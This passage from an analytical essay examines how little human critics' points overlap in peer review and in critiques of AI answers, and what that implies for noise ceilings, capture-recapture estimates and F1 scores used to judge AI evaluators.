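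However, the model was lenient, rejecting only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers raised overall. Twenty experienced researchers labelled flaws from 30 of the papers, and the model agreed with them on validity 76.8% of the time. Because the model rejected so few flaws, most of the disagreement probably came from flaws that it accepted and the researchers rejected. Phan and colleagues also report that it tended not to reject flaws, especially generic ones.

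The researchers describe the agreement on validity as strong, based on an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.875. But a model that accepted every flaw would score 0.87 if the researchers accepted 77% of them, so the score is weak evidence that the model can tell valid flaws from invalid ones. A stricter judge would reject more flaws of both kinds and could find a larger difference between them.

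The researchers' labels give better evidence that single reviewers find serious problems. The researchers marked 53 flaws raised by only one reviewer as both valid and critical. The model accepted 50 of these (94%), about the same rate as for valid critical flaws raised by several reviewers (93%). So a rule that kept only shared points would discard real and important criticisms. These 53 cases don't show what share of all single-reviewer points is valid, because they include only points the researchers had marked as valid.

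### When reviewers answer the same questions

Reviewers usually choose what to write about, so two reviews of the same manuscript can have no topic in common. Journals can prevent this by asking every reviewer the same questions. *Structured peer review* reports on a pilot of this approach at 23 Elsevier journals and gives figures for reviewer agreement on 107 manuscripts.

| Question | Full or partial agreement |
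|---|---|
| Are the flow and structure of the manuscript good? | 72% |
| Does it state its limitations clearly? | 67% |
| Does it need more, fewer or better tables and figures? | 64% |
| Does it give enough detail for others to repeat the study? | 60% |
| Does it state its aims and rationale clearly? | 58% |
| Do the data support the interpretation and conclusions? | 53% |
| Are the statistics appropriate and well described? | 52% |

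Counting by category would show complete overlap here, because every reviewer who answers a question has commented on its topic. But the reviewers often disagreed about the answer, even when partial agreement counted as agreement. Some of the agreement in these percentages is also due to chance. If the answers were yes or no and each reviewer independently said yes 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of manuscripts by chance alone.

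Reviewers agreed least on the statistics and the conclusions, which matter more than structure does to whether a study is right. A fixed list of questions can ensure that reviewers cover these subjects, but the reviewers may still contradict each other.

### Critiques of AI answers

There is much less evidence about people who criticise AI answers, and most of it comes from tasks other than writing a critique. Some studies ask people to tick categories of flaws, and others ask them to rate critiques someone else wrote. People can agree more easily on these tasks than when they are simply asked to find what is wrong with an answer.

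*Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) studied the explanations that language models gave for their answers to multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Crowd workers ticked which of eight kinds of flaw each explanation had, such as incorrect information, missing information or irrelevant reasoning. In 91.9% of cases, at least two workers ticked the same kind of flaw.

This sounds like near-perfect agreement, but chance alone could produce much of it. Suppose that three annotators each tick categories at random. If everyone ticks one of the eight, at least two of them will share a category 34% of the time. If everyone ticks two, the figure rises to 89%:

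1 − (15/28 × 6/28) = 0.89

Here 15/28 is the chance that the second annotator avoids both of the first one's categories, and 6/28 is the chance that the third avoids all four categories chosen by the first two. Annotators could tick more than one category, and Gu and colleagues don't report how many they usually ticked. The annotators probably agreed more than random guessers would, but the 91.9% figure doesn't show by how much.

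The categories are also broad. Two people who tick "incorrect information" may have different sentences in mind, and one of them may be wrong. Language models wrote the critiques and the workers rated them, so the study has no human-written critiques to compare.

The workers also gave the explanations similar scores. In 89% of cases, all their scores were within one point of their average on a scale from 0 to 5. But people can give an explanation the same score because of different flaws.

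In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators compared each pair of AI answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. The dataset's kappa of 0.89 covers only the judgments that remained.

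Suppose five annotators score a pair of answers 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3, where negative scores favor the first answer. The cleaned data keeps only 3, 2 and 2, which look almost unanimous. This produces clear training labels but hides that two of the five annotators preferred the first answer.

Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the written reasons. They found a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", in 49.4% of the reasons and a word about clarity in 49.5%. Length or detail came up in 31.2%, helpfulness in 16.5% and complexity in 9.2%. These totals cover the whole dataset, so they don't show whether two annotators gave the same reason for the same choice.

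If two annotators picked their reasons independently at these rates, they would share at least one of the five categories about half the time, so a shared category would be weak evidence that they agreed. The instructions also ranked correctness above clarity and clarity above length, which would make their categories overlap even more often.

The original HelpSteer3 critiques could be used to test directly how often critics raise the same points, because three people criticised each answer. In the destination wedding example, only one of the three named a flaw, so they had no criticism in common. Applying the method of Liang and colleagues to the whole dataset would show how typical this is. Without such a measurement, it is hard to judge the best evaluator in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which recovered about 40% of the human points. A second peer reviewer would probably recover a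 smaller share, but a second annotator might do better than a second reviewer, because AI answers are shorter than papers and some of their flaws are easier to check.

### Rating critiques and finding flaws

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured agreement between people who rate critiques of computer code. They trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Paid programmers compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique missed a serious problem, whether it contained trivial complaints or made-up bugs, and how good it was overall.

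For part of the data, a programmer had inserted a bug into the code and written a description of it. The raters saw this description and judged whether each critique had caught the bug. They agreed with each other more on this than on any other question, including whether a critique was complete or contained trivial complaints.

Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was especially low for ordinary ChatGPT code that had received a poor rating, and much higher for code with an inserted bug. Raters had a description of the bug only when it had been inserted, and McAleese and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to this description, which gives raters something concrete to look for.

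This is plausible, but the two sets of code also differed in other ways. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the bugs ChatGPT produced naturally, so a critique that missed one was more clearly bad. The team also broke ties at random when a rater gave two critiques the same score, which pulls agreement towards 50%. If ties were more common without a known bug, random tie-breaking would explain part of the gap.

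The high agreement when the bug is known is also little evidence of how often two programmers would find that bug themselves. A rater who has read the bug's description only needs to check whether the critique mentions the bug, while the programmers who wrote critiques had to find it unaided. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught substantially fewer inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT. The team attributed this mainly to people writing fewer comments.

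People can also agree because they have missed the same flaw. McAleese and colleagues studied ChatGPT answers that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When a second annotator judged such answers without help, they gave a substantially lower rating in only 6% of cases. CriticGPT then critiqued many of these answers, and annotators reviewed the ones where it had flagged a problem. When they could see its critique, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases.

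The two percentages cover different answers. The second group includes only answers that CriticGPT had found fault with, so they were probably worse. CriticGPT also sometimes reports bugs that don't exist, and an annotator may have believed a false criticism. But unless most of the 24% were false alarms, many of the answers had serious flaws that the first annotator had missed, and a second annotator working alone would often have missed them too.

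## Why two correct critics can share no point

Two critics can both be right about a paper and still have no criticism in common, because each has found flaws that the other missed. This is probably the main reason why reviews overlap so little, but there are others. Suppose that reviewer A of the chest X-ray paper objects that it leaves out the best existing software, and reviewer B doesn't make this point. There are four possible explanations:

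- B missed the flaw.
- A is mistaken, and the paper does include that software.
- B noticed the flaw but considered it too minor to mention.
- B disagrees, and praises the comparisons as thorough.

Only an open contradiction is visible in the reviews. In the other three cases, B's review doesn't mention the missing software, so a developer who has only the two reviews can't tell whether A found a real problem that B missed, made a mistake, or raised a trivial point.

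### Contradictions, false points and differences in weight

Open contradictions between reviewers are fairly rare. In *When Reviewers Lock Horn*, Kumar, Ghosal and Ekbal (2023) collected 28,497 pairs of reviews, each pair on the same paper, from 8,582 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. In 60% of the pairs, the reviewers never expressed opposite opinions about the same aspect of the paper, such as its clarity or originality. Two experienced researchers read 1,500 pairs and found a contradiction in 227 (15%). If those 1,500 pairs came only from the 40% with opposite opinions, the rate for all pairs would be about 6%.

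The team counted two statements as contradictory if they were very unlikely to be true at the same time. Some of the examples don't seem to meet that test. One reviewer praised an image compression method because it visibly outperformed JPEG 2000, while another found the comparison uninteresting because hardly anyone uses that format. Both could be right, and they differ only in how much the result matters. But the count also leaves out subtler contradictions, because the team looked only for explicit ones.

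Reviewers contradicted each other most often about clarity. Kumar and colleagues suggest that reviewers differ in their expertise, command of English and interest in the topic. If so, a specialist who finds a paper clear and an outsider who finds it confusing may both be describing their own experience accurately.

The number of contradictions also depends on how strictly one defines them. Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Disagree*, had annotators grade contradictions from mild to severe. A severe one pairs "The paper is clearly written" with a complaint that the presentation is "overly confusing". A mild one might pair vague praise for the writing with a complaint about one section. Annotators agreed well on severe contradictions (kappa 0.72) but less on mild ones (0.47). The study found contradictions in 352 of 800 pairs, but this isn't the rate in an ordinary sample,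 because a language model had preselected pairs that seemed likely to contain one.

False points are harder to count. Phan and colleagues treat a point as invalid if the reviewer made it up, misread the paper or asked for something unreasonable. Their lenient model rejected about 5% of the points in human reviews, but its disagreements with experienced researchers suggest the true share could be close to a quarter.

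False points wouldn't explain the low overlap even if a fifth of the human-raised flaws the model accepted were false and each false one came from a single reviewer. Removing them would lower the share of flaws raised by only one reviewer from 83.6% to (836 − 200) / (1,000 − 200) = 79.5%.

Giving readers the same list of flaws can show how differently they weigh them. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, did this at the end of an experiment with 260 readers, half of them medical students. The readers first looked for discrepancies, meaning statements that can't both be true, in a published study of a stem cell treatment for heart failure. The researchers then gave them a copy with the known discrepancies marked and asked whether the study's conclusions were correct. Of the 65% who responded, 49% thought the conclusions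 were wrong, 22% thought they were right, and 29% gave no clear verdict.

These readers had all seen the same flaws, so missed flaws can't explain why their verdicts differed. The researchers couldn't agree on which discrepancies were the most serious. Critics who weigh the same flaws differently can therefore disagree a lot about verdicts. It is unclear how often this also reduces the overlap between their critiques, because that depends on how often critics notice a flaw and decide not to mention it.

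### A model of critics who miss flaws

In the simplest model of overlap, critics differ only because each misses some flaws. The model assumes that a paper has N flaws, that each critic has the same chance p of finding each one, and that critics work independently and make no false points. On average, Reviewer A finds pN flaws and Reviewer B finds a share p of those, so the expected hit rate is p.

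Both critics find p²N flaws, and together they find 2pN − p²N different ones. The overlap as a share of all the flaws raised, which is the Jaccard index, is therefore:

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

With k critics, the share of the raised flaws that come from just one of them is:

k × p × (1 − p)^(k − 1) / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

The top of this fraction is the chance that exactly one critic finds a given flaw, and the bottom is the chance that at least one does. Results for a few values of p are:

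| Share of flaws each critic finds (p) | Overlap between two critics | Raised flaws that come from only one of four critics | Flaws that all four critics miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 85% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 69% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 54% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 27% | 6% |

These critics never make a mistake and share the same taste, yet most of the flaws they raise come from only one of them unless p is well above 0.3. Low overlap alone is therefore not evidence that critics' reports are unreliable. The work may just have many more flaws than one person can find.

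### Experiments with planted errors

Overlap gives only an indirect estimate of p. Researchers have measured it directly by inserting known errors into manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported.

In the largest of these experiments, 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ each assessed the same three papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) had put nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine. Training, either in person or from a self-taught package, had little effect on the reviewers who received it. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may improve error detection slightly.

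At the rate for the first paper, many pairs of reviewers would have found completely different errors. If all nine were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, the chance that two reviewers had no major error in common would be:

(1 − 0.287²)⁹ = 0.46

The chance that both reviewers find a particular error is 0.287². So the reports of nearly half the pairs would have no major error in common, although everything they said about those errors was correct.

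The real proportion was probably lower, because one error was much easier to find than the rest. That error was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors overall, and more than 60% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers may therefore have disagreed about verdicts partly because they found different flaws, although those who had already decided to reject a paper may also have listed more of its errors.

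An earlier experiment had similar results. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and none of the reviewers spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report found two on average. Hiding the authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers tend to plant mistakes that a reviewer ought to recognise. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials. The 260 readers in the stem cell experiment examined a study with 39 discrepancies, none of them planted. The average reader found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

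In one of these discrepancies, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. The numbers also implied that one patient scored −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. None of the 260 readers noticed this. Finding such errors takes arithmetic that few people do while reading, and the median reader spent 20 minutes on the task. But experience and more time helped only a little, since readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

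For the more conspicuous errors in a manuscript, then, p is around 0.25 to 0.33. It must be lower across all of a paper's flaws, because the figure for natural discrepancies is far lower, and even the list of those was incomplete. The researchers knew of 37 before the experiment, and the readers found two more.

### Why the measured overlaps imply different detection rates

In the simple model, the hit rates that Liang and colleagues measured imply a p of 0.29 for the Nature journals and 0.35 for ICLR, or about 0.25 and 0.31 after correction for excess matches. The 83.6% share of flaws raised by only one reviewer implies a p of only about 0.11 if each paper had four reviewers, or 0.16 if it had three. The two sets of papers were different, but reviewers of one are unlikely to have been two or three times as thorough as reviewers of the other. At least one of the model's assumptions must be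 wrong.

One of them is that flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose that a paper has 10 easy flaws, which each critic has a 50% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which each critic has a 5% chance of finding:

flaws each critic finds = (10 × 0.5) + (30 × 0.05) = 6.5

flaws both critics find = (10 × 0.5²) + (30 × 0.05²) = 2.575

hit rate = 2.575 / 6.5 = 40%

Each critic finds only 16% of the 40 flaws, but the hit rate is 40% because most of the flaws they find are easy ones that the other critic is likely to find too. A hit rate therefore overestimates how thorough critics are. Real flaws also vary this much in how easy they are to find. In the stem cell study, 18% of readers noticed the easiest discrepancy and nobody noticed the hardest.

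Unequal difficulty can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. With four reviewers per paper, Phan and colleagues' data could produce a hit rate of 35% only if at least three reviewers had raised each repeated flaw, and all four had raised half of them. Some flaws are obvious enough for that, but it's hard to believe that almost none were raised by exactly two reviewers.

Differences in how the studies matched points probably explain most of the remaining gap between the two estimates. GPT-4 counted too many points as matches in one study, and unmerged duplicates may have lowered the overlap in the other. The true rate at which a second reviewer repeats a point probably lies between the two estimates. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which raises this rate, so the share of all flaws that one reviewer finds is probably nearer the lower estimate.

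Specialisation reduces overlap. Imagine a paper with 10 statistical flaws and 10 medical ones. A statistician finds half of the statistical flaws and a doctor finds half of the medical ones. Each has found a quarter of all the flaws, so the model predicts a hit rate of 25%, but the actual rate is zero. Some journals create this situation deliberately. In 1997, the Annals of Emergency Medicine began sending every original research article to a methodology and statistics reviewer as well as to regular reviewers (Day, Schriger and colleagues, *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*).

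Human and AI reviewers also emphasise different things. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared human reviews of 300 ICLR submissions with reviews by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The AI reviewers more often criticised missing comparisons with other methods, while the humans more often brought up how much computation a method needed. An AI evaluator could therefore be as thorough as a human critic and still match fewer of that critic's points than a second human would.

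False points have a similar effect, since another critic is unlikely to make the same mistake. If a fifth of A's points are false and B repeats none of them, the hit rate falls from p to 0.8p.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between two critics also helps estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They might net 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 10% of the fish in a later catch have marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about 10% of the population, so the lake has about 1,000 fish.

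With critics, A's points are the marked fish. The share of them that B also found is an estimate of how thorough B is. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give the resulting formulas for two people who search for the same things:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

missed by both ≈ (found by A only × found by B only) / found by both

In the ICML submission that Phan and colleagues describe, the humans together found 11 valid flaws and an AI reviewer also found 11, with two in common. That gives an estimated total of 11 × 11 / 2, or about 60 flaws. The humans and the AI found 20 different flaws between them, so about 40 would remain undiscovered.

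This estimate is very fragile. If a researcher had matched one more pair of points, for three shared flaws in total, the estimated number of undiscovered flaws would drop from 40 to 21. Webster and Kemp also derive a probability distribution for the total number of flaws, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. With two shared flaws and no prior knowledge of the total, the distribution has a mean of about 50 undiscovered flaws and a standard deviation of about 60. For the ICLR submission on which humans and AI each found 14 flaws with none in common, the simple formula divides by zero, so it gives no estimate.

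The method makes the same assumptions as the simple model, so it goes wrong in the same ways. Unequal difficulty makes its estimates too low. In the example with 10 easy and 30 hard flaws, the formula gives a total of 6.5² / 2.575, or about 16, when there are 40. The hard flaws hardly ever appear on either list, so they have little influence on the result.

Specialisation has the opposite effect, because two specialists share few points even if together they have found most of the flaws. This is one reason to suspect that 60 is too high for the ICML submission, where one list came from humans and the other from an AI system.

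False points inflate the estimate too. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, tested this on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They estimated how often one file of the proof uses something from another, and had a complete record to check against. A simple text search produced a list that was 81.8% correct. Combining this list with the complete record gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number, which is 1/0.818. They point out that this follows from the algebra, because false entries lengthen the list without adding to the overlap. When both lists contain errors, the effects multiply. If a fifth of each critic's points are false and none of the false points match, the estimated number of flaws will be 1 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.56 times the true number.

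Software engineers have the most experience applying the method to critics. They have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The estimates tend to be too low. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared several versions of the method and found none accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimation and proposed correcting it with a factor based on past experience. An ICLR paper has three to five reviewers and HelpSteer3 has three critiques per answer, so the method is better suited to showing that many flaws remain than to counting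 them.

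## How disagreement limits the score an AI evaluator can reach

Even a perfect AI evaluator would often disagree with human critics, because human critics disagree with each other. The highest score it could get against their noisy critiques is called the noise ceiling. In journal peer review, a perfect evaluator's scores could correlate with a single reviewer's at no more than about 0.58. If evaluators are instead scored on how well their points match a critic's, one that finds every flaw can score lower than an ordinary critic.

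### The ceiling for scores

A reviewer's score has two parts:

score = quality of the work + noise

Quality here means the average score that an unlimited number of reviewers would give, including any error they all share. Noise is whatever makes one reviewer depart from that average. A perfect evaluator gives each work its quality score. Since noise is unrelated to quality, the evaluator's correlation with one reviewer is:

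standard deviation of quality / standard deviation of scores = √reliability

Bornmann and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.34, which limits an AI evaluator's score to √0.34 ≈ 0.58. Their lower estimate of 0.23 gives a limit of 0.48.

Two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.34 because both contain noise. An evaluator whose scores correlate with a single reviewer's at 0.34 is therefore about as accurate as one more reviewer. At 0.45, it would be about as accurate as the average of three reviewers. A perfect evaluator would add no noise of its own, but the noise in the reviewer's scores would still limit the correlation to 0.58.

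Agreement between humans is a poor upper limit for an AI evaluator's score, though developers often use it as the standard. For *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts and a language model labelled the quality of 226 points from reviews. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.624, higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.597), and the researchers took this as support for the model's labels. If their measure behaves like a correlation, a perfect labeller's agreement with the experts could have reached about 0.77 (√0.597).

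Averaging several reviewers cancels some of the noise and raises the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers, where R is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For four reviewers with a reliability of 0.34 each, this is 1.36 / 2.02 = 0.67, and the ceiling is √0.67 = 0.82.

| Reviewers averaged | Ceiling if R = 0.34 | Ceiling if R = 0.23 |
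|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The NeurIPS 2021 experiment offers a check on these numbers. If R were 0.34, the average scores of two committees of four should correlate at 0.67. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.586 for the final scores and 0.575 for the scores before discussion. Running the formula backwards for committees of four gives the earlier estimate of 0.26 for one reviewer:

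R = 0.586 / (4 − 3 × 0.586) = 0.26

The ceiling for predicting the average score of a committee of any size is √0.586 = 0.77, a little below the 0.82 in the table.

Disagreement between reviewers also limits how well an evaluator can score on verdicts. Two reviewers whose scores have a correlation of 0.34 put a pair of papers in the same order 61% of the time. A perfect evaluator would have a correlation of 0.58 with one reviewer and would agree with that reviewer's order 70% of the time. An evaluator that disagrees with a reviewer's order in 30% of cases could therefore be making no mistakes.

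The ceiling is similar in at least one task outside peer review. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people graded the written reasons that forecasters gave for their predictions. Grades from pairs of raters correlated at 0.33 on a five-point scale, which implies a ceiling of 0.57. Merging the five grades into three lowered the correlation to 0.26 and the ceiling to 0.51, so a coarser scale can make a good evaluator look worse.

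An evaluator can exceed the ceiling if it has information about the reviewer's noise. For example, it might be able to predict that a certain reviewer will score harshly, or the reviewer might have consulted the same model before scoring the paper. In such cases, higher agreement with the reviewer would not mean better judgment.

### When a model agrees with reviewers more than a human does

At least one model comes closer to a panel's average score than a human reviewer does. *Style over Substance* (2026) tested this on 504 ICLR papers by setting one reviewer aside and comparing that reviewer's score and each model's score with the average of the other reviewers' scores. Closeness was 1 minus the distance from that average, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It was 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.835 for the human reviewers, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

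This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because the measure rewards an evaluator for avoiding extreme scores. Suppose that R is 0.34, that three reviewers remain on each panel and that scores follow a normal distribution. The variance of the difference from the panel's average, in units of the variance of one reviewer's scores, would be:

- 0.66 + 0.22 = 0.88 for the human reviewer
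- 0.34 + 0.22 = 0.56 for a program that gives every paper the same average score
- 0.22 for a perfect evaluator

The typical distance is proportional to the square root of these numbers. Since the human's closeness was 0.835, the program would score about 0.87 without reading any papers, and a perfect evaluator would score about 0.92. Claude scored well above the human but only slightly above the program.

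Claude distinguished between papers to some extent. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it scored the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. Correlation would have been a better measure than closeness because an evaluator can't raise its correlation by giving every paper the same score.

### The ceiling for points

Critics also leave out flaws, so the ceiling for matching their points needs a separate calculation. Suppose that a work has N valid flaws, and that the reference critique contains a share p of them and nothing false. An evaluator that lists all N flaws matches pN points:

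recall = pN / pN = 1

precision = pN / N = p

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2p / (1 + p)

If an evaluator lists every real flaw and nothing else, but the reference contains only 30% of those flaws, the evaluator's precision is 0.30 because the metric counts the other 70% of its points as mistakes. Even with a recall of 1, its F1 is only 0.46.

If all flaws were equally easy to find, a less thorough evaluator would also have a precision of 0.30, because each valid point would have a 30% chance of being in the reference. Precision would then depend on how thorough the human critic was, not on how many flaws the evaluator found.

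Phan and colleagues measured p directly for conference papers. An average human review contained 31% of the critical flaws and 25% of the minor ones in their verified lists, which gives F1 ceilings of 0.47 and 0.40. The true ceilings are probably lower, since the lists leave out any flaw that no human or AI reviewer raised.

Newer data allow for a much lower ceiling. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to extract and group the criticisms in ICLR reviews. In the 2026 round, reviews contained 7.2 points on average, and three reviews together contained 19.9 different points. An evaluator that made all 19.9 would have a precision of 7.2 / 19.9 = 0.36 against one of the reviews, and an F1 of 0.53. But two reviews shared only 0.61 points on average, so the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 7.2² / 0.61, or about 85, flaws. An evaluator that listed all 85 would have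 an F1 of 0.16. The estimate of 85 is very rough, partly because the language model missed about a fifth of the matches that three other models identified by majority vote.

If flaws were equally easy to find, a complete evaluator would at least beat an ordinary critic, who would have an F1 of p. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and this can reverse the result. Take the earlier example of a paper with 10 easy flaws (a 50% chance of being found) and 30 hard ones (5%). Against one critic's 6.5 points, three evaluators would score as follows:

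| Evaluator | Points listed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds what an ordinary critic finds | 6.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lists all the easy flaws and no hard ones | 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Lists all 40 flaws | 40 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The evaluator that finds every flaw has the lowest F1 against a single critique, and the evaluator with the highest F1 reports none of the hard flaws. F1 against a single critique therefore partly measures how conventional an evaluator's criticisms are. The evaluator that finds every flaw does have the highest recall, but an evaluator can also raise its recall by making many bad points.

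A study of real reviews shows that the share of a human reviewer's points an AI recovers can reveal little about the quality of its criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. An AI reviewer recovered 27.1% of a human reviewer's points on average, almost the same as the 25.8% recovered by a second human. But on a combined rating of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

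The length of the reviews may explain part of that lead. The AI reviewers could make at most five points, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, so the humans could include more minor criticisms. Even so, the matching scores did not reflect the difference in ratings.

### Is 40% a low score?

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the best of 19 models recovered about 40% of the points in human critiques of AI answers. Wang and colleagues concluded that models have substantial room for improvement and aren't yet reliable substitutes for human annotators. But they compared the models only with the human critiques and with each other, so the study doesn't show how many of those points a second human would have recovered.

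In peer review, a second human reviewer makes fewer than 40% of the points that the first one made. The share was 25.8% in the study by Kim and colleagues and 29% to 35% in the earlier GPT-4 study, and Gusev's counts for ICLR 2026 imply about 8% (0.61 / 7.2). If annotators of AI answers overlapped this little, 40% would be an excellent score for an AI evaluator, but they may overlap more than peer reviewers do.

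The test also lowers scores by limiting models to five reasons. Suppose that a comparison between two answers has 12 valid points and the annotators were equally likely to raise any of them. A model that could identify all 12 could list only five, which would include 5/12 = 42% of the annotators' points on average. A perfect evaluator could then score about the same as the best model did. In practice some points are more obvious than others, so a model could do better than this by guessing which ones the annotators raised.

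Each list also combines the comments of three annotators, with repetitions and contradictions removed. In the example with easy and hard flaws, a critic would recover 40% of one colleague's points but only 35% of three colleagues' merged points, because hard flaws make up a larger share of the merged list.

Other datasets don't establish this limit either. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human reasons for 2,205 comparisons of AI answers in seven languages. They report 11,025 annotations across five criteria, exactly one per comparison and criterion, so one person's reason can't be checked against another's. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 19% between the critiques of their 12-billion-parameter evaluator and the human ones, but they also give no human score for comparison.

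Researchers could get the missing number from the HelpSteer3 critiques behind the 40% result. They could build each list from two of the three annotators' critiques and score the third annotator against it, with the same limit of five reasons. Including the third annotator's comments in the list would give that annotator credit for matching their own points, which in the example would raise the score from about 40% to 50%.

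Until someone does this, we can't say whether 40% is low or high. Comparisons between models are more informative because all the models are scored against the same references. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, though it chose the better answer about as often. Noise in the human lists is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Learning more than the test can show

An evaluator can judge answers more accurately than its score against human critics suggests, because a noise ceiling limits only the score. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of answers, one answer contains a false statement, and that annotators prefer the accurate answer 70% of the time. A model trained to predict the most likely verdict will learn to prefer the accurate answer every time. But if developers test it on new verdicts from the same annotators, its measured accuracy will be 70%.

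The model can learn this even if only one person judged each pair, because the same kind of flaw appears in many answers. The annotators' mistakes point in different directions and cancel out.

If the model's own mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = 0.7 × true accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − true accuracy)

An evaluator only as accurate as one annotator would score 58%, and a perfect one would score 70%. The test would therefore measure a true 30-point difference in accuracy as only 12 points.

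Disagreement between human critics may be one reason why Wang and colleagues found that verdict accuracy no longer separates the best models clearly. Li and colleagues tested six open reward models, whose accuracy ranged only from 73% to 79% on HelpSteer3's human verdicts. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, it ranged from 57% to 83%. Noisy labels would produce the narrow range on HelpSteer3, but so would similar preferences learned from similar data.

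A model can outperform its critics in this way only under certain conditions:

- **The critics' errors must be independent.** If most annotators prefer the false statement because it sounds confident, the model will learn to prefer it too.
- **There must be enough examples of each kind of flaw.** The number of verdicts needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the annotators' margin over 50%. If they are right 60% of the time instead of 70%, the model needs about four times as many.
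- **The model must learn the typical verdict.** A model that imitates individual annotators, including how often they err, will be no more accurate than they are. Taking the majority of many sampled verdicts can remove much of this imitated noise.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models learn real skill from noisy critiques. Wang and colleagues trained evaluators on HelpSteer3 in two ways that differed only in the reward. One version was rewarded for the right verdict alone, and the other also had to match the human reasons. They tested both on JudgeBench, where correct answers can be verified without relying on annotators' opinions. Rewarding the reasons raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

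After this training, the evaluator recovered 37% of the human points in the HelpSteer3 test, up from 25%. So training on the critiques improved its judgment, even though it still missed most of the annotators' points. But the experiment has no human score on JudgeBench, so we can't tell whether the evaluator became better than the annotators.

Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 verdicts. Performance improved as they added critiques, so noise had not yet stopped the gains. GPT-5.2's high ratings in the study by Kim and colleagues show that a model can outperform individual critics. But GPT-5.2 learned from far more than critiques, so averaging out the noise in critiques may explain little of its performance.

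### Why omissions don't average out

Averaging reduces random errors in scores because they go in both directions, but it can fail for the points in a critique, because an omission always makes the critique less complete. If only 30% of critics mention a certain flaw, a model that learns to write the typical critique will leave it out. Adding more critiques doesn't help, because most of those will leave it out too.

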